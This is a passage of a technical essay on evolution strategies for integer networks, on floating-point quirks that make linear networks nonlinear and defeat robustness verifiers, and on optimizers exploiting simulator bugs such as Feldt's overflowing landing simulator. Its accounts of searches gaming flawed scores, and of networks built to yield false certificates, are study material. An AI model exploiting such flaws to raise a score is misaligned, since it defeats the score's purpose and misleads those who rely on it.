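That is possible because clipping has no jump. Its slope is 1 inside the range and 0 outside, much like the slope of ReLU, so backpropagation can use it as long as the programmer includes the clip in the formula. EGG therefore doesn't repeat the most striking part of the 2017 experiment, in which ES used an effect missing from the formula. Sarkar and colleagues used ES because it can train whole-number weights directly and doesn't have to work backwards through every character a recurrent network has read.

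In principle, a network needs no nonlinearity other than clipping. *On Expressive Power of Quantized Neural Networks under Fixed-Point Arithmetic* (Park, Park and Hwang, 2024) proves that networks without activation functions can represent every function from lists of fixed-point numbers to fixed-point numbers, if the machine rounds each layer's output back into the format. One such format consists of the whole numbers from −127 to 127. Whole-number weights and inputs give whole-number sums, so the only nonlinearity in that format is the clipping of sums that fall outside the range.

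However, the theorem assumes high-precision biases. EGG's GRU layers have biases, but its feed-forward blocks do not. Apart from the effect of the dropped bits, negating the input of a feed-forward block negates its output, so the block cannot compute even an absolute value.

### Training with a million copies

With ordinary ES, the GPU would use each perturbed weight in a single multiplication and spend most of its time fetching numbers from memory. EGGROLL, the low-rank method, builds the perturbation of an m × n matrix M from two random lists, a with m numbers and b with n. It changes the weight in row i and column j by a multiple of aᵢ × bⱼ. For an input u, this changes the layer's output by a multiple of (u·b)a, which the GPU can compute by taking one dot product and scaling one list. The main product with M uses the same weights for every copy, so the GPU can compute it for the whole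 population in one large multiplication. For a 256 × 256 matrix, each copy needs 512 random numbers instead of 65,536. These savings make a population of 2^20 (1,048,576) practical on a single GPU.

Each low-rank perturbation is very restricted, but an update sums many of them, so it can still change the matrix in any direction. The restriction adds little noise. If the score is linear over the range of the perturbations, a formula from Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, gives 1.6% more variance than ordinary ES for a 256 × 256 matrix. They also constructed a function for which the average low-rank update moves away from a maximum, so the method doesn't work for every function.

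Training EGG also keeps the updates in whole numbers:

1. For each pair of opposite perturbations, the program records +1, −1 or 0, depending on which copy predicted the text better.
2. It multiplies each perturbation by this result and adds up the products for each weight.
3. If the total for a weight is beyond a threshold, the weight moves by 1 in that direction. Otherwise it stays where it is.

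The threshold rises during training. With the recommended schedule, the share of weights that move falls from nearly all of them at the start to 40% after 100 steps and 6% after 1,000. (The printed formula for the threshold contains (1 − α)/2, where α is this share. It should be 1 − α/2 to produce the behaviour that the paper describes.)

The recommended perturbations change a weight by about 1, which is a sixteenth of its typical starting size. The program adds their effect to the 32-bit sum, so it doesn't have to round each perturbed weight to a whole number.

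### The result on MiniPile

The tested model has 6 layers of width 256 and about 4.86 million parameters. It learned to predict the next character in MiniPile, a small and varied collection of text. Sarkar and colleagues compared it with a Transformer, the design behind most current language models, of the same depth and width:

| | EGG | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Best test loss, bits per byte | 3.40 | 3.58 |
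| Number format | int8, with 32-bit sums | float32 |
| Training method | ES | Backpropagation with plain SGD |
| Relative GPU-hours | about 180, for the largest population | 1 |

A lower loss is better, and assigning equal probability to all 256 byte values would score 8. A loss of 3.40 is equivalent to choosing among 10.6 equally likely characters, and 3.58 to choosing among 12. Both models are poor by current standards, since large language models score below 1 on similar text.

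The two models were trained on the same amount of text per step, but EGG used far more computation. A step covers 100 characters from each of 16 sequences, or 1,600 characters. With 2^20 copies, 65,536 process each sequence, so the population processes 105 million characters per update.

This shows that ES can train a recurrent integer model from scratch, which was far from obvious. A population of 2 did much worse on the same data, so the large population matters. But the comparison doesn't show that ES trains better than backpropagation. Plain SGD trains Transformers poorly, and practitioners normally use Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. EGG's training didn't adapt step sizes this way either, so the choice of SGD is understandable. A baseline with 180 times the computation could also have used a much larger network on the same text.

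The models differ in design, number format and training method, and any of these could account for the gap of 0.18 bits. The result therefore does not show that clipping is a good activation function.

More text per step might have lowered EGG's loss further. In tests with other settings, a population of N copies needed at least about N/4,096 sequences per step for near-optimal results. By that rule, 16 sequences are enough for 65,536 copies, while 2^20 copies would need 256 sequences.

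### What remains nonlinear in exact arithmetic

Although EGG has no explicit activation functions, it isn't a linear network. Its layer normalisation and its GRU would be nonlinear even on a machine with perfect arithmetic:

| Part | What it does | Linear in exact arithmetic? |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward block | Multiplies by two weight matrices in a row | Yes |
| Addition of each block's output to a running total | Adds two lists | Yes |
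| Layer normalisation | Divides a list by its mean absolute value | No |
| GRU | Multiplies activations by each other | No |

Layer normalisation keeps activations at a stable size by dividing them by their mean absolute value. Doubling the input also doubles this mean, so the output stays the same instead of doubling.

The GRU uses a gate, a number that determines how much of the old state to replace. With rounding and clipping left out, the new state is

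h = s + g × (c − s),

where s is the old state, g the gate and c the proposed new state. The gate depends linearly on s and on the input. The proposal c already contains a product of the gate and s, and the formula multiplies it by the gate again. One step of the GRU is therefore a cubic function of its input and state, and the degree grows with every further character.

In exact arithmetic, only the feed-forward blocks would collapse. Each block's two matrices, with 524,288 weights in total, would reduce to a single matrix of 65,536. These blocks hold about 65% of the model's parameters, so it matters whether clipping makes them useful. But the model as a whole could learn nonlinear patterns even if clipping contributed nothing.

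Sarkar and colleagues call EGG a nonlinear recurrent network. They say that replacing tanh and the logistic function with the identity in its GRU is "sufficient due to the nonlinearity already present in the clipped addition". The training run supports the claim that the identity is sufficient, but it doesn't test whether clipping is the reason, because the products in the GRU are also a source of nonlinearity. Clipping does keep the gate between 0 and just under 1, and without that limit the cubic recurrence could easily diverge.

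### How often EGG clips

The scaling rule is designed to give activations a standard deviation of 16, so the limit of 127 is almost eight standard deviations from zero. Layer normalisation raises the standard deviation to about 20 for the values that enter a feed-forward block. Even then, if the block's hidden values are normally distributed, clipping would affect fewer than one in a billion of them at the start of training. The feed-forward blocks therefore start out very nearly linear.

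The running total, by contrast, spreads more widely through the network because every GRU and feed-forward block adds to it. For the first character of a text, when the state is still zero, the total's standard deviation grows from 16 to about 43 after three layers and 58 after six. By this estimate, the program clips about 0.3% of the values halfway through the network and 3% at the end. Some clipping therefore happens from the first step, but not in the blocks that most need a nonlinearity.

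Clipping is rare at the start, but training could quickly make it more common. With random weights, most of the products in a unit's sum cancel. If the weights come to match the signs of the unit's inputs, the products add up instead. The result is then about 204, even with weights no larger than at the start, and clipping would cut it to 127.

The right shift is a second source of nonlinearity, and it affects nearly every value. It always rounds down, by half a unit on average, which turns a straight line into a staircase with steps of 1. With activations of about 20, these steps are similar in relative size to those of Murphy's plus64 function, which hardly improved on a linear network. EGG might benefit more from them, because ES can respond to steps that Murphy's training method ignored.

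The published ablations vary only the population size and the amount of text per step, so they don't separate these effects. The simplest test would be to store the hidden values of the trained feed-forward blocks in 16 bits. At width 256 no hidden value can exceed 16,129, so the hidden values would no longer be clipped, and everything else would stay the same. If the loss hardly changed, the blocks were making little use of clipping. Training a version with a single matrix in place of each block would show whether the blocks need a nonlinearity at all, and adding ReLU would show whether an ordinary activation function works better.

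### Later versions and related work

In a post about the first version, Sarkar and colleagues reported a loss of 3.41 with 2^18 copies, at 10 million characters per second on one H100 GPU. The revised paper extends the population to 2^20 and reports a best loss of 3.40. The two versions divided the text among the copies differently, so the difference of 0.01 doesn't measure the benefit of the larger population.

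Nobody appears to have published an independent measurement of EGG's loss or a test of its clipping. *EGGROLL in C*, by a programmer known as d0rc, reimplements the method for ordinary processors, mainly Apple's, with no floating-point arithmetic in the training loop. This makes the method easier to inspect, but the program trains on whatever text file the user supplies, so it doesn't replicate the MiniPile comparison.

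Most follow-up work starts from models that are already trained. Sarkar and colleagues also used EGGROLL to repair a 7-billion-parameter model after converting its large weight matrices to int8. The converted model could not solve any problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level maths questions, and training restored some of this ability. The model was not designed to use clipping in place of activation functions, so the experiment is evidence only about ES and integer weights.

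Kaya and Hashemi made the method more efficient by scoring each perturbation in one direction instead of both and comparing the score with the average of the others. For the same number of runs, this roughly halved the squared error of the estimated update. They tested it on pretrained language models of up to 14 billion parameters. EGG's update rule uses only the sign of the score difference within each pair of opposite perturbations, so it would need a new scoring rule to use this improvement.

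Networks can also be trained with integers by methods other than ES. *Memory-Efficient Integer-Only Training of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) cites work on integer training and inference from as early as 2018, along with several methods for backpropagation in fixed-point arithmetic. For models that already have low-precision weights, *Evolutionary fine tuning of quantized convolution-based deep learning models* (2026) describes a simpler evolutionary method that changes randomly selected weights in one layer at a time. *Fine-Tuning Low-Bit Models with Gradient in Quantized Code Space* (2026) instead uses gradients to choose which discrete changes to try, and gives a local analysis of why this can beat a blind search.

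## What a linear architecture guarantees once it runs in finite precision

A network without activation functions computes a linear function in exact arithmetic, whatever its weights. But the architecture guarantees almost nothing in floating-point arithmetic, because a large enough linear network with suitable weights can compute any function over a wide range of floating-point inputs. A property proved for the network's exact linear function can therefore be false for the program that runs.

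### Linear networks that compute arbitrary functions

The classical theorem that networks with a suitable activation function can approximate any continuous function assumes exact real arithmetic. It excludes linear networks because a composition of linear layers is still linear.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) proved in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* that, for any function of d real inputs, continuous or not, some floating-point network reproduces it up to rounding when every input is a floating-point number between −1 and 1. The network's output is exactly the function's value rounded to the nearest floating-point number. An exact match is possible because there are only finitely many inputs. Float32 has about 2.13 billion values from −1 to 1, so a function of one input is a table with about 2.13 billion rows.

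The theorem holds for all the usual formats of 16 bits or more and for any activation function that meets three conditions. Leaving out the limits on the sizes of the numbers involved, they are:

1. The function outputs exactly 0 for one input and a value of moderate size for another, and the inputs between them give outputs between these two.
2. At some threshold, the output changes between one floating-point number and the next. All inputs below the threshold give outputs on one side of this change, and all inputs above it give outputs on the other side.
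3. The output doesn't move away from its value at the threshold too steeply. (The permitted slope is enormous in float32.)

The identity function meets all three conditions because it outputs 0 at 0 and 1 at 1, increases everywhere, and has a slope of 1. A network with the identity as its activation function is linear, so the theorem also covers linear networks. Their nonlinearity comes from the rounding inside each layer.

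Conversely, an activation function that is constant across the range of finite floating-point numbers and rises only beyond it meets the conditions of the exact-arithmetic theorem but is useless on a computer.

Hwang and colleagues also prove a result about straight-line programs, which are fixed lists of operations with no branches or loops. Using only floating-point additions, multiplications and constants, such programs can reproduce the outputs of any program that always halts, takes finite floating-point numbers and returns finite or infinite ones. The result excludes infinite inputs because adding to infinity or multiplying it never gives a finite number. Murphy's 8-bit processor, built from half-precision rounding, is a hand-made example of what the theorem allows in general. The theorem doesn't cover speed, but Murphy's frame rate suggests that such programs are likely to be slow.

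### A step made from two additions

The basic part in the proof is a step, a function that gives one value up to a threshold and another value above it. For inputs between 0 and 1, float32 can produce one with two additions:

T(x) = (x + 2^23) − 2^23.

A network with two linear layers of one unit each, weights of 1, and biases of 2^23 and −2^23 nominally computes T(x) = (x + 2^23) − 2^23 = x. In float32, however, it rounds any x between 0 and 1 to a whole number, because float32 holds only whole numbers between 2^23 and 2^24. Murphy's half-precision sums with 1741 round in the same way. The tie at x = 0.5 goes to 0, so T is 0 up to and including 0.5 and 1 above it.

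The same trick can combine steps. Let s and t be the outputs of two steps, each 0 or 1. Then T((s + t)/2) is 1 only when both are 1, because a single 1 gives 0.5, which T maps to 0.

The proof needs steps at every possible threshold, even between two neighbouring floating-point numbers. To build each step, Hwang and colleagues use the first layer to move inputs on either side of the threshold to either side of a fixed number. Later layers add and subtract constants until rounding has merged all the values on each side into one. A step up and a step down together select an interval, d intervals select a box in d dimensions, and boxes together select any set of inputs. Adding the functions that select these sets, with the right weights, gives the target function.

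T works at ordinary scale, so it doesn't matter whether the machine flushes subnormal numbers. T relies on the machine storing the first sum in float32. If the machine kept the sum in float64, where numbers just above 2^23 are 2^-29 apart, the step would disappear and T(x) would be almost exactly x.

### Other summation orders, inexact activations and gradients

The 2025 theorem assumes that the machine adds from left to right, which graphics processors generally don't do. *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders* removes this assumption. For any fixed order of addition, four layers are enough to represent any function of the inputs, although the layers may have to be extremely wide. With the identity as the activation function, the result covers all float32 inputs smaller than 2^126 in magnitude. The network can depend on the order, so the theorem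 doesn't provide one set of weights that works for every order.

The same paper allows for small errors in how software computes activation functions. For functions such as tanh, the error can be up to ten times the spacing between neighbouring floating-point numbers over the range from 0 to 8. A linear network doesn't need this allowance, because its activation function returns its input unchanged, with no approximation.

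In finite precision, networks with the identity activation can represent every function, but networks with some nonlinear activations, such as cosine, cannot. To represent every function, a network needs, for any two inputs, some choice of first-layer weights and biases that gives them different outputs. Cosine is flat near 0, so it gives the same output for 0 and for 2^-149, the smallest positive subnormal number. A large enough weight would move the second input out of the flat region, or make it large enough to change the sum when added to a larger bias, but the same weight would overflow on the largest inputs.

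Both theorems assume that the machine keeps subnormal numbers, so neither applies to Foerster's setup. They are false as stated on a machine that flushes subnormal inputs to zero, because every network on it would give the same output for 2^-149 as for 0.

In 2026, Park and colleagues extended the theory to gradients computed by automatic differentiation. With ReLU, tanh or any of four other common activation functions, seven layers are enough for a network to produce arbitrary outputs and, at the same time, arbitrary computed gradients with respect to its input. A network could give the right output everywhere while its computed gradient was zero everywhere.

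In finite precision, a linear network can represent any outputs, but its computed gradient with respect to the input is constant. Automatic differentiation uses only the network's weight matrices, so it returns the same gradient at every input, even if the implemented function has many steps.

### What the theorems leave open about training

A theorem that some set of weights exists doesn't provide a way to find them or guarantee that the network will be a practical size. The construction is in effect a lookup table. For a network with 784 float32 inputs between −1 and 1, such as one for MNIST, the table would have about 10^7313 rows.

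A network of fixed size can represent only a tiny fraction of all functions, whatever its arithmetic. Foerster's network has 669,706 weights and biases, which take up 21.4 million bits and so allow at most 2^21,430,592 different settings. That is too few to cover every way of labelling more than about 6.5 million images with the ten digits, and there are 10^1888 possible images of MNIST's size with 256 grey levels. This limit leaves open whether the network can memorise the labels of MNIST's 60,000 training images.

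Trained linear networks at ordinary scale show little sign of this ability. Flattening barely changed the accuracy of Murphy's identity networks. The constructions need constants such as 2^23, and there is no obvious reason why training from small random weights would produce them. Backpropagation also computes the same gradient on both sides of every step. The theorems make the 2017 result less surprising, but the evidence that training can find such useful weights still comes from the experiments.

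### Proofs about the nominal function

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network has some property for every input in a given set, which is usually too large to test one input at a time. The obvious first step for a verifier that assumes exact arithmetic is to collapse the layers of a linear network into one. If the network has no biases, the verifier could then prove additivity, the rule that f(u + v) = f(u) + f(v). It could also find the largest possible output over a range of inputs with a few additions.

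The earlier XOR network that relies on flushing has no biases, and its layers collapse into a single layer with two weights of zero. The verifier would conclude that the output is 0 for every input. On a machine that flushes subnormals,

f(1,0) + f(0,1) = 1 + 1 = 2, but f(1,1) = 0.

Additivity fails, and so does the bound on the output, because inputs that add up to slightly less than 2 give an output of slightly less than 2. The proof is valid for real numbers, but its conclusion doesn't apply to a program that computes with floating-point numbers.

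In this example, collapsing the layers gives an exact bound for the nominal function but a false one for the implemented function. Suppose the verifier instead tracked the range of possible values through the network one operation at a time, still in exact arithmetic. If x and y lie between 0 and 1, then g and 4h each lie between 0 and 2 in normalised units, so the output g − 4h must lie between −2 and 2. This range is much too wide for the nominal function, because the calculation ignores that g and 4h always move together, but it happens to contain everything the machine outputs.

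### False proofs for deployed networks

Ordinary networks with activation functions can also behave differently in floating-point arithmetic than in exact arithmetic. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) pointed out that earlier work on verification rarely discussed floating-point arithmetic. They argue that a verifier that handles it incorrectly gives no safety guarantee against an attacker who can choose the inputs or the network itself.

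*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) gives the most detailed answer to how much this matters for a network that nobody has tampered with. An input is robust if the network assigns the same class to every other input within a distance ε of it. The verifier first computes a Lipschitz constant L, an upper limit on how fast the winning class's lead can shrink as the input changes. It certifies the input if that lead is greater than L × ε.

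L is usually an overestimate, so one might hope that the slack would absorb any rounding. Murray tested this on a verifier that does its own calculations exactly and comes with a formal proof of correctness. Any false certificate therefore has to come from rounding in the network. There were three results:

- False certificates do exist for normally trained networks. In float32 they appeared at distances between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, far too small to matter in practice. In half precision the distances were between 0.0004 and 0.009.
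- At the distances that people normally use, such as 0.3 for MNIST, a search starting from the test images found no false certificates for the normally trained float32 networks.
- In networks with weights deliberately chosen to amplify rounding, false certificates appeared at the normal distances. The altered MNIST network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, and 24 of its 9,549 certificates were false. The corresponding figures were 204 certificates for a set of clothing images and 370, or 7.9%, for CIFAR-10.

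The search could have missed some, so these counts are minimums. The verifier issued nearly the same certificates for the normal and altered MNIST networks because their nominal functions are nearly the same. The certificates held for the normal networks only because the rounding errors were small, which the verifier never checked. Foerster's network is more like the altered ones, although nobody designed it to mislead a verifier.

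*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes theoretical from practical soundness. Some verifiers handle their own rounding carefully enough that their bounds on a network's exact output are trustworthy, which makes them theoretically sound. Practical soundness requires bounds on the output of the deployed program, which can depend on the order of additions and the machine's precision. Szász et al. built networks that behave differently when these details change, and every verifier they tested could be made to give wrong results.

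### What a sound proof costs

One response is to verify the floating-point program, including every rounding. This is easy in principle for the networks in the theorem of Hwang and colleagues. Propagating intervals through them with floating-point operations gives the exact minimum and maximum outputs over any box of inputs. A network that computes by rounding can therefore still be verifiable, though these networks are specially constructed.

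For others, the main limitation is scale. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) studied general-purpose software verifiers on neural network code and noted that such tools scale poorly to large networks. According to Murray, the largest network in their benchmark has 170,000 parameters, and the verifiers solve few of the problems. Foerster's network, which was small even for 2017, has almost four times as many.

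A cheaper method is to keep the proof about the nominal function and add a margin for rounding. Murray starts from a standard description of a single floating-point operation:

computed result = exact result × (1 + δ) + η.

In float32, |δ| is at most 2^-24. If the machine keeps subnormals, |η| is at most 2^-150 for a multiplication and zero for an addition. Carrying these errors through the layers gives a total E that bounds how much rounding can change the winning class's lead, both at the original input and anywhere within ε of it. The new test requires the lead to be greater than L × ε + E. It rejected every known false certificate and issued none for the altered networks at the normal distances.

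The price is that it also rejects some inputs that are probably robust. Running the network in float64 as well, and measuring how far the two versions differ, recovers part of the loss:

| Data set | Certified, assuming exact arithmetic | Certified with a rounding margin | Certified with a margin tightened by float64 measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
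| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes (characters) | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes (characters) | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

The margin removes a modest share of the certificates except on CIFAR-10, where it removes more than half. The CIFAR-10 images have more input values, and those values are larger relative to ε, so the possible rounding error is larger compared with the change that the test has to rule out. Network size doesn't explain the loss, because the 62-class EMNIST network has the same hidden layers and loses few certificates. Each check takes a few milliseconds on a laptop. In half precision, the margin is so large that the method certifies nothing.

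Flushing subnormals to zero raises the limit on the underflow error η to 2^-126, and additions can then cause this error as well as multiplications. The change is still negligible for ordinary float32 networks, and a certificate that uses the larger limit is valid whether or not the machine flushes.

In Foerster's network, the final multiplication by 2^125 turns an error of 2^-126 into 1/2. If all 512 units of the second hidden layer had errors of this size, the vector of errors would have a length (the square root of the sum of squares) of √512 × 1/2, or 11.3 in normalised units. By the earlier estimate for an average image at the start of training, the layer's values before flushing have a length of about 13.3. A valid margin would be almost as large as the signal, even before counting errors from the first layer, and so would be useless. A more careful calculation could reduce the margin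 only to a limited extent, because the network does depart that far from its nominal function.

The remaining option is to fix the processor, the libraries, the order of additions and the flushing mode, and to verify the network for that combination only. This removes the uncertainty that Szász and colleagues exploit, but the operator gives up faster libraries and has to repeat the proof after an upgrade. The rounding margin is more flexible in that it covers every order of addition within a layer, but it doesn't cover libraries that merge several operations into one or accelerators that use reduced precision.

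Jia and Rinard suggest using quantized networks to avoid floating-point problems altogether. The order of addition doesn't affect integer sums as long as they fit in the available bits, so a model like EGG should give the same results on any machine that follows its definition. The verifier must still account for clipping and dropped bits, or it will wrongly collapse the feed-forward blocks. Converting an existing network to integers can also reduce accuracy, as it did for the 7-billion-parameter model.

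### The same weights on another machine

The same weights and code can therefore compute different functions on different machines. On a machine that keeps subnormal numbers, the XOR network no longer computes XOR. Foerster's trained network would be almost linear there, and nobody has reported how accurate it would be.

A saved network usually doesn't show whether subnormals will be flushed to zero when it runs. Manino and colleagues observe that common exchange formats for neural networks hide most details of the implementation, including number types and numerical optimisations. Flushing can also be hard to turn off. When Murray compared TensorFlow's results with correctly rounded ones, TensorFlow was flushing both subnormal inputs and subnormal results in float32 and float64, and there was no supported way to stop it. Murray ran the models with different software instead, because the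 main proofs assume that the machine keeps subnormals.

For an ordinary network, such a switch changes the scores too little to notice. If a network depends on flushing, its accuracy on one machine is evidence only about machines that treat small numbers the same way. At startup, a program could check for flushing by halving 2^-126 and testing whether the result is zero. It would have to check each library separately, because the 2017 network works only if TensorFlow's own operations flush small numbers and cuBLAS does not.

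## Whether the results show that optimizers exploit arithmetic quirks

Foerster's network came to depend on flushing because ES scored it on a machine that flushes. Nothing in that explanation is special to float32 or to handwritten digits, so it is tempting to extend it to every optimizer and every quirk of arithmetic. The general argument has five steps:

1. An optimizer gets its scores by running the program, so they reflect the implemented function.
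2. The implemented function differs from the nominal one.
3. The search can reach settings where the difference is large, and can detect it there.
4. Using the difference raises the score.
5. The optimizer will therefore tend to use it.

The conclusion nearly follows from the other four steps, but it also requires that exploiting the quirk be easier than other ways of raising the score, because a search takes whichever improvements are easiest to reach. Foerster's network had no activation functions, so arithmetic was the only possible source of nonlinearity. In a network with tanh after every layer, flushing tiny numbers to zero would help much less.

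The 2017 experiment supports some of the steps and builds in others:

| Step | What the experiment supports | What Foerster built in |
|---|---|---|
| Scores reflect the implemented function | True of any method that runs the network | The choice of ES |
| The two functions differ | The arithmetic shows this even without training | The size of the difference, which is negligible at ordinary scale |
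| The search can reach and detect the difference | Detection, since ES needs only scores | Reach, since the constant 2^125 puts hidden values near the threshold from the start |
| Using the difference raises the score | Training accuracy of over 99%, against 94% | The absence of any other nonlinearity |
| The optimizer tends to use it | One reported success | Nothing, but the number of attempts is unknown |

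Murphy's grad1 networks had even more help, because training used a table of slopes that described the quirk. Training can also make a network depend on a quirk that brings it little benefit, as happened with the plus64 network for CIFAR-10.

### Who brought the network to the threshold

An obvious objection is that a person found the quirk, not the search. Foerster knew where float32 arithmetic breaks down, wrote that scale into the code and started the search there. On this view, the experiment shows that a search can exploit flushing, but not whether it would discover flushing unprompted. The post fits this reading, since OpenAI asks there whether the nonlinearity "could be exploited".

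One can reply that Foerster supplied the threshold, but the code doesn't specify which of the 1,024 hidden units should fall below it for a "3" and stay above it for an "8". ES had to learn that from scores alone, so the experiment is more than a hand-built trick like the XOR network.

The reply is correct, but it applies equally to every ReLU network, where a programmer writes the ReLU and training determines which units switch off for which images. Foerster showed that ES can train with an activation function that exists only in the arithmetic and that differentiation software ignores. That is a real finding, even if random features account for part of the gain. The objection still stands, because the finding concerns what happens after the network reaches the threshold.

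### A scale that ES can train

Suppose we replace the constant 2^125 in the code with 2^k, start k at 0 so that the network begins at ordinary scale, and let ES train k along with the weights. Would ES increase k to 125?

The nominal function doesn't depend on k at all. In the implemented function, k matters only because it sets the flushing threshold, apart from rounding in the last digits. By the earlier estimate for an average image at the start of training, flushing has these effects, with thresholds in normalised units:

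| k | Threshold | First-layer units flushed | Share of the layer's sum of squares lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^-38 | none | none |
| 100 | 0.000000015 | 0.0000025% | practically none |
| 120 | 0.016 | 2.6% | 0.001% |
| 123 | 0.125 | 21% | 0.5% |
| 124 | 0.25 | 40% | 3.6% |
| 125 | 0.5 | 71% | 23% |
| 126 | 1 | 97% | 78% |
| 127 | 2 | 99.998% | 99.95% |

At k = 100, the machine would flush less than one first-layer sum to zero, on average, in a pass through all 60,000 training images. The score is essentially flat for more than 100 units of k, then changes within a few units. Just beyond that, the network stops working.

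On the flat stretch, ES gets no signal about k, but its estimate for k still contains noise from the other parameters, so k wanders at random. Suppose the noise moves each parameter by about 1/16, the typical size of a starting weight in the later layers, over a full training run. A random walk's distance grows with the square root of the number of steps, so wandering 120 units would take about (120 × 16)², or 3.7 million, times as long. k is also equally likely to move the other way, towards −127, where hidden values start to overflow.

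Training the scale directly, instead of its exponent, would take even more steps. The scale would have to grow from 1 to 4.3 × 10^37, which would take about 2 × 10^39 steps of 0.02, all in the same direction.

Another obstacle may be that ES pushes k back down near the threshold. It tests a change in k with almost the same weights as before, and those weights developed while the network was linear. Flushing the smallest hidden values to zero would probably lower the score at first, and any benefit would come only after the weights adapted.

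ES would almost certainly not reach 2^125, although this conclusion comes from a calculation rather than an experiment. Whether a search gets there depends on how far it can move at once. A programmer who had never heard of subnormal numbers could train a fresh network at 2^k for each whole number k from −126 to 127, which takes 254 training runs, and would probably notice a strange rise in accuracy near k = 125. If every k from 123 to 126 works, choosing k at random would succeed about once in 64 tries.

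Flat scores have stopped real searches too. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) configured a chip with a genetic algorithm, which breeds new candidates from the best existing ones. Early attempts failed because the score depended only on whether the output voltage was above or below a threshold. Thompson concluded that the score had to reward very small improvements.

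### Overflow in an aircraft simulator

In other cases, searches found numerical quirks without being directed towards them. The best-documented case of overflow is in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand accounts by researchers who use evolutionary methods.

In 1997 the software engineer Robert Feldt was evolving programs to control the brakes that stop a landing aircraft with a cable. Feldt expected this to take many generations, but nearly perfect programs appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. Feldt found no bugs in the evolutionary algorithm and then checked the simulator. When the aircraft's hook caught the cable, a large enough force overflowed the calculation, and the simulator sometimes recorded the force as zero. Programs that triggered this error got a perfect score because zero force meant no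 stress on the aircraft or the pilot, though they would have subjected a real aircraft to an enormous force.

Feldt is a co-author of the collection, so the account is first-hand, but it dates from 21 years after the event and leaves the mechanism unclear. It describes floating-point overflow in which numbers "roll-over" to zero. Under the IEEE standard, an overflowing floating-point number normally becomes infinity, while integers roll over. Either the calculation used an integer somewhere, or a later step turned the infinity into zero, for example by dividing a finite number by it.

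This search had no long flat stretch to cross, if the 1997 programs resembled the later ones in Feldt's *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases* (1999). Those programs combined measurements and constants using the four basic arithmetic operations and, in some runs, the exponential function. The expression exp(exp(7)) exceeds float64's limit of about 1.8 × 10^308. A single mutation can therefore change a program's output by hundreds of orders of magnitude, whereas ES moves each weight only slightly.

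Another story in the collection supports this explanation. In a 1997 student competition in five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board, one evolved player chose its moves through units with an exponential activation function, so it could pick squares extremely far away. When it did, opponents' programs tried to enlarge their boards to include the square, ran out of memory and crashed, and the evolved player won. Again, an exponential made extreme numbers easy to produce, and the reward was immediate.

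Lehman and colleagues don't say how Feldt fixed the simulator, but later results suggest the loophole was gone by then. Many of the 400 programs in the 1999 paper failed on fast, heavy aircraft, and Feldt concluded in his thesis, *Biomimetic Software Engineering Techniques for Dependability* (2002), that the task was too hard for the evolutionary algorithm. Programs that could still produce a recorded force of zero would have done much better. In *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (1998), Feldt warned that the scoring environment must be free of errors, because it evaluates every program and is therefore "a single point of failure".

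Feldt noticed the overflow because the scores were too good too early. A linear network that correctly classifies over 99% of MNIST's training images should raise the same suspicion.

### Simulated creatures and coarse time steps

Physics simulators also depart from their equations because they advance time in finite steps. In work published in 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures to swim. The simulator used Euler's method, which assumes that forces stay constant during each step. The errors were small for ordinary movements but could build up for fast ones. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts rapidly, which let them gain energy from the errors and swim unrealistically fast. Sims patched the simulator, and later creatures swam in physically plausible ways.

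Nick Cheney and colleagues had a related problem with soft robots built from small cells. To save computation, their simulator based its time step on the number of cells, with larger steps for smaller bodies on the assumption that they were more stable. The search produced bodies with only a few cells, and the steps were then so large that the bottom cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed these cells back out, and the resulting vibration moved the robots across the floor. The team increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum body size and changed how the simulator calculated the time step.

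This is the closest real counterpart to the trainable scale. The time step corresponds to k, and the search changed it although nobody intended it to. The two cases probably differ in how far the search must go before it is rewarded. A body has a limited number of cells, and removing a few could make the simulation coarse enough to matter, while k would have to move more than 100 units without any reward.

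Lehman and colleagues chose 32 stories from 90 that were submitted after a call for anecdotes. Researchers had no reason to submit a run in which the search could have exploited overflow but didn't. The collection therefore shows that optimizers sometimes discover arithmetic quirks unprompted, but it doesn't show how often, so it can't establish that they "tend" to use them.

### Exploits, resources and design features

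The same quirk can be an exploit, a resource or a design feature, depending on what the designer intended. It is an exploit if using it raises the score but defeats the score's purpose. It is a resource if it serves that purpose even though the designer didn't plan to use it. It is a design feature if the designer put it there for that use.

Under these definitions, clipping can be either an exploit or a design feature. A landing simulator might store the force in the cable as an 8-bit integer, in units of 2 kilonewtons (kN), and clip it at 127, so that the largest force it can record is 254 kN. If the cable's limit is 360 kN, as in Feldt's later experiments, a program that brakes with 500 kN would appear safe. A program that relies on this clipping is using an exploit. EGG also clips at 127, but there it is a design feature, because Sarkar and colleagues chose clipping to replace activation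 functions.

Whether flushing was a resource or a design feature in the 2017 network depends on whose intentions count. TensorFlow's developers did not intend networks to compute with flushing when they turned it on, so to them it was a resource. Foerster chose the scale to use the flush, which makes it a design feature of that network. By these definitions it was not an exploit, although OpenAI uses the word, because the network was meant to recognise digits and did recognise new ones.

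The same use of underflow, with the same weights and arithmetic, would be an exploit if the designer had wanted a truly linear network, perhaps because a verifier was going to collapse its layers, but had scored the network only on accuracy.

### A circuit that depended on unconnected parts

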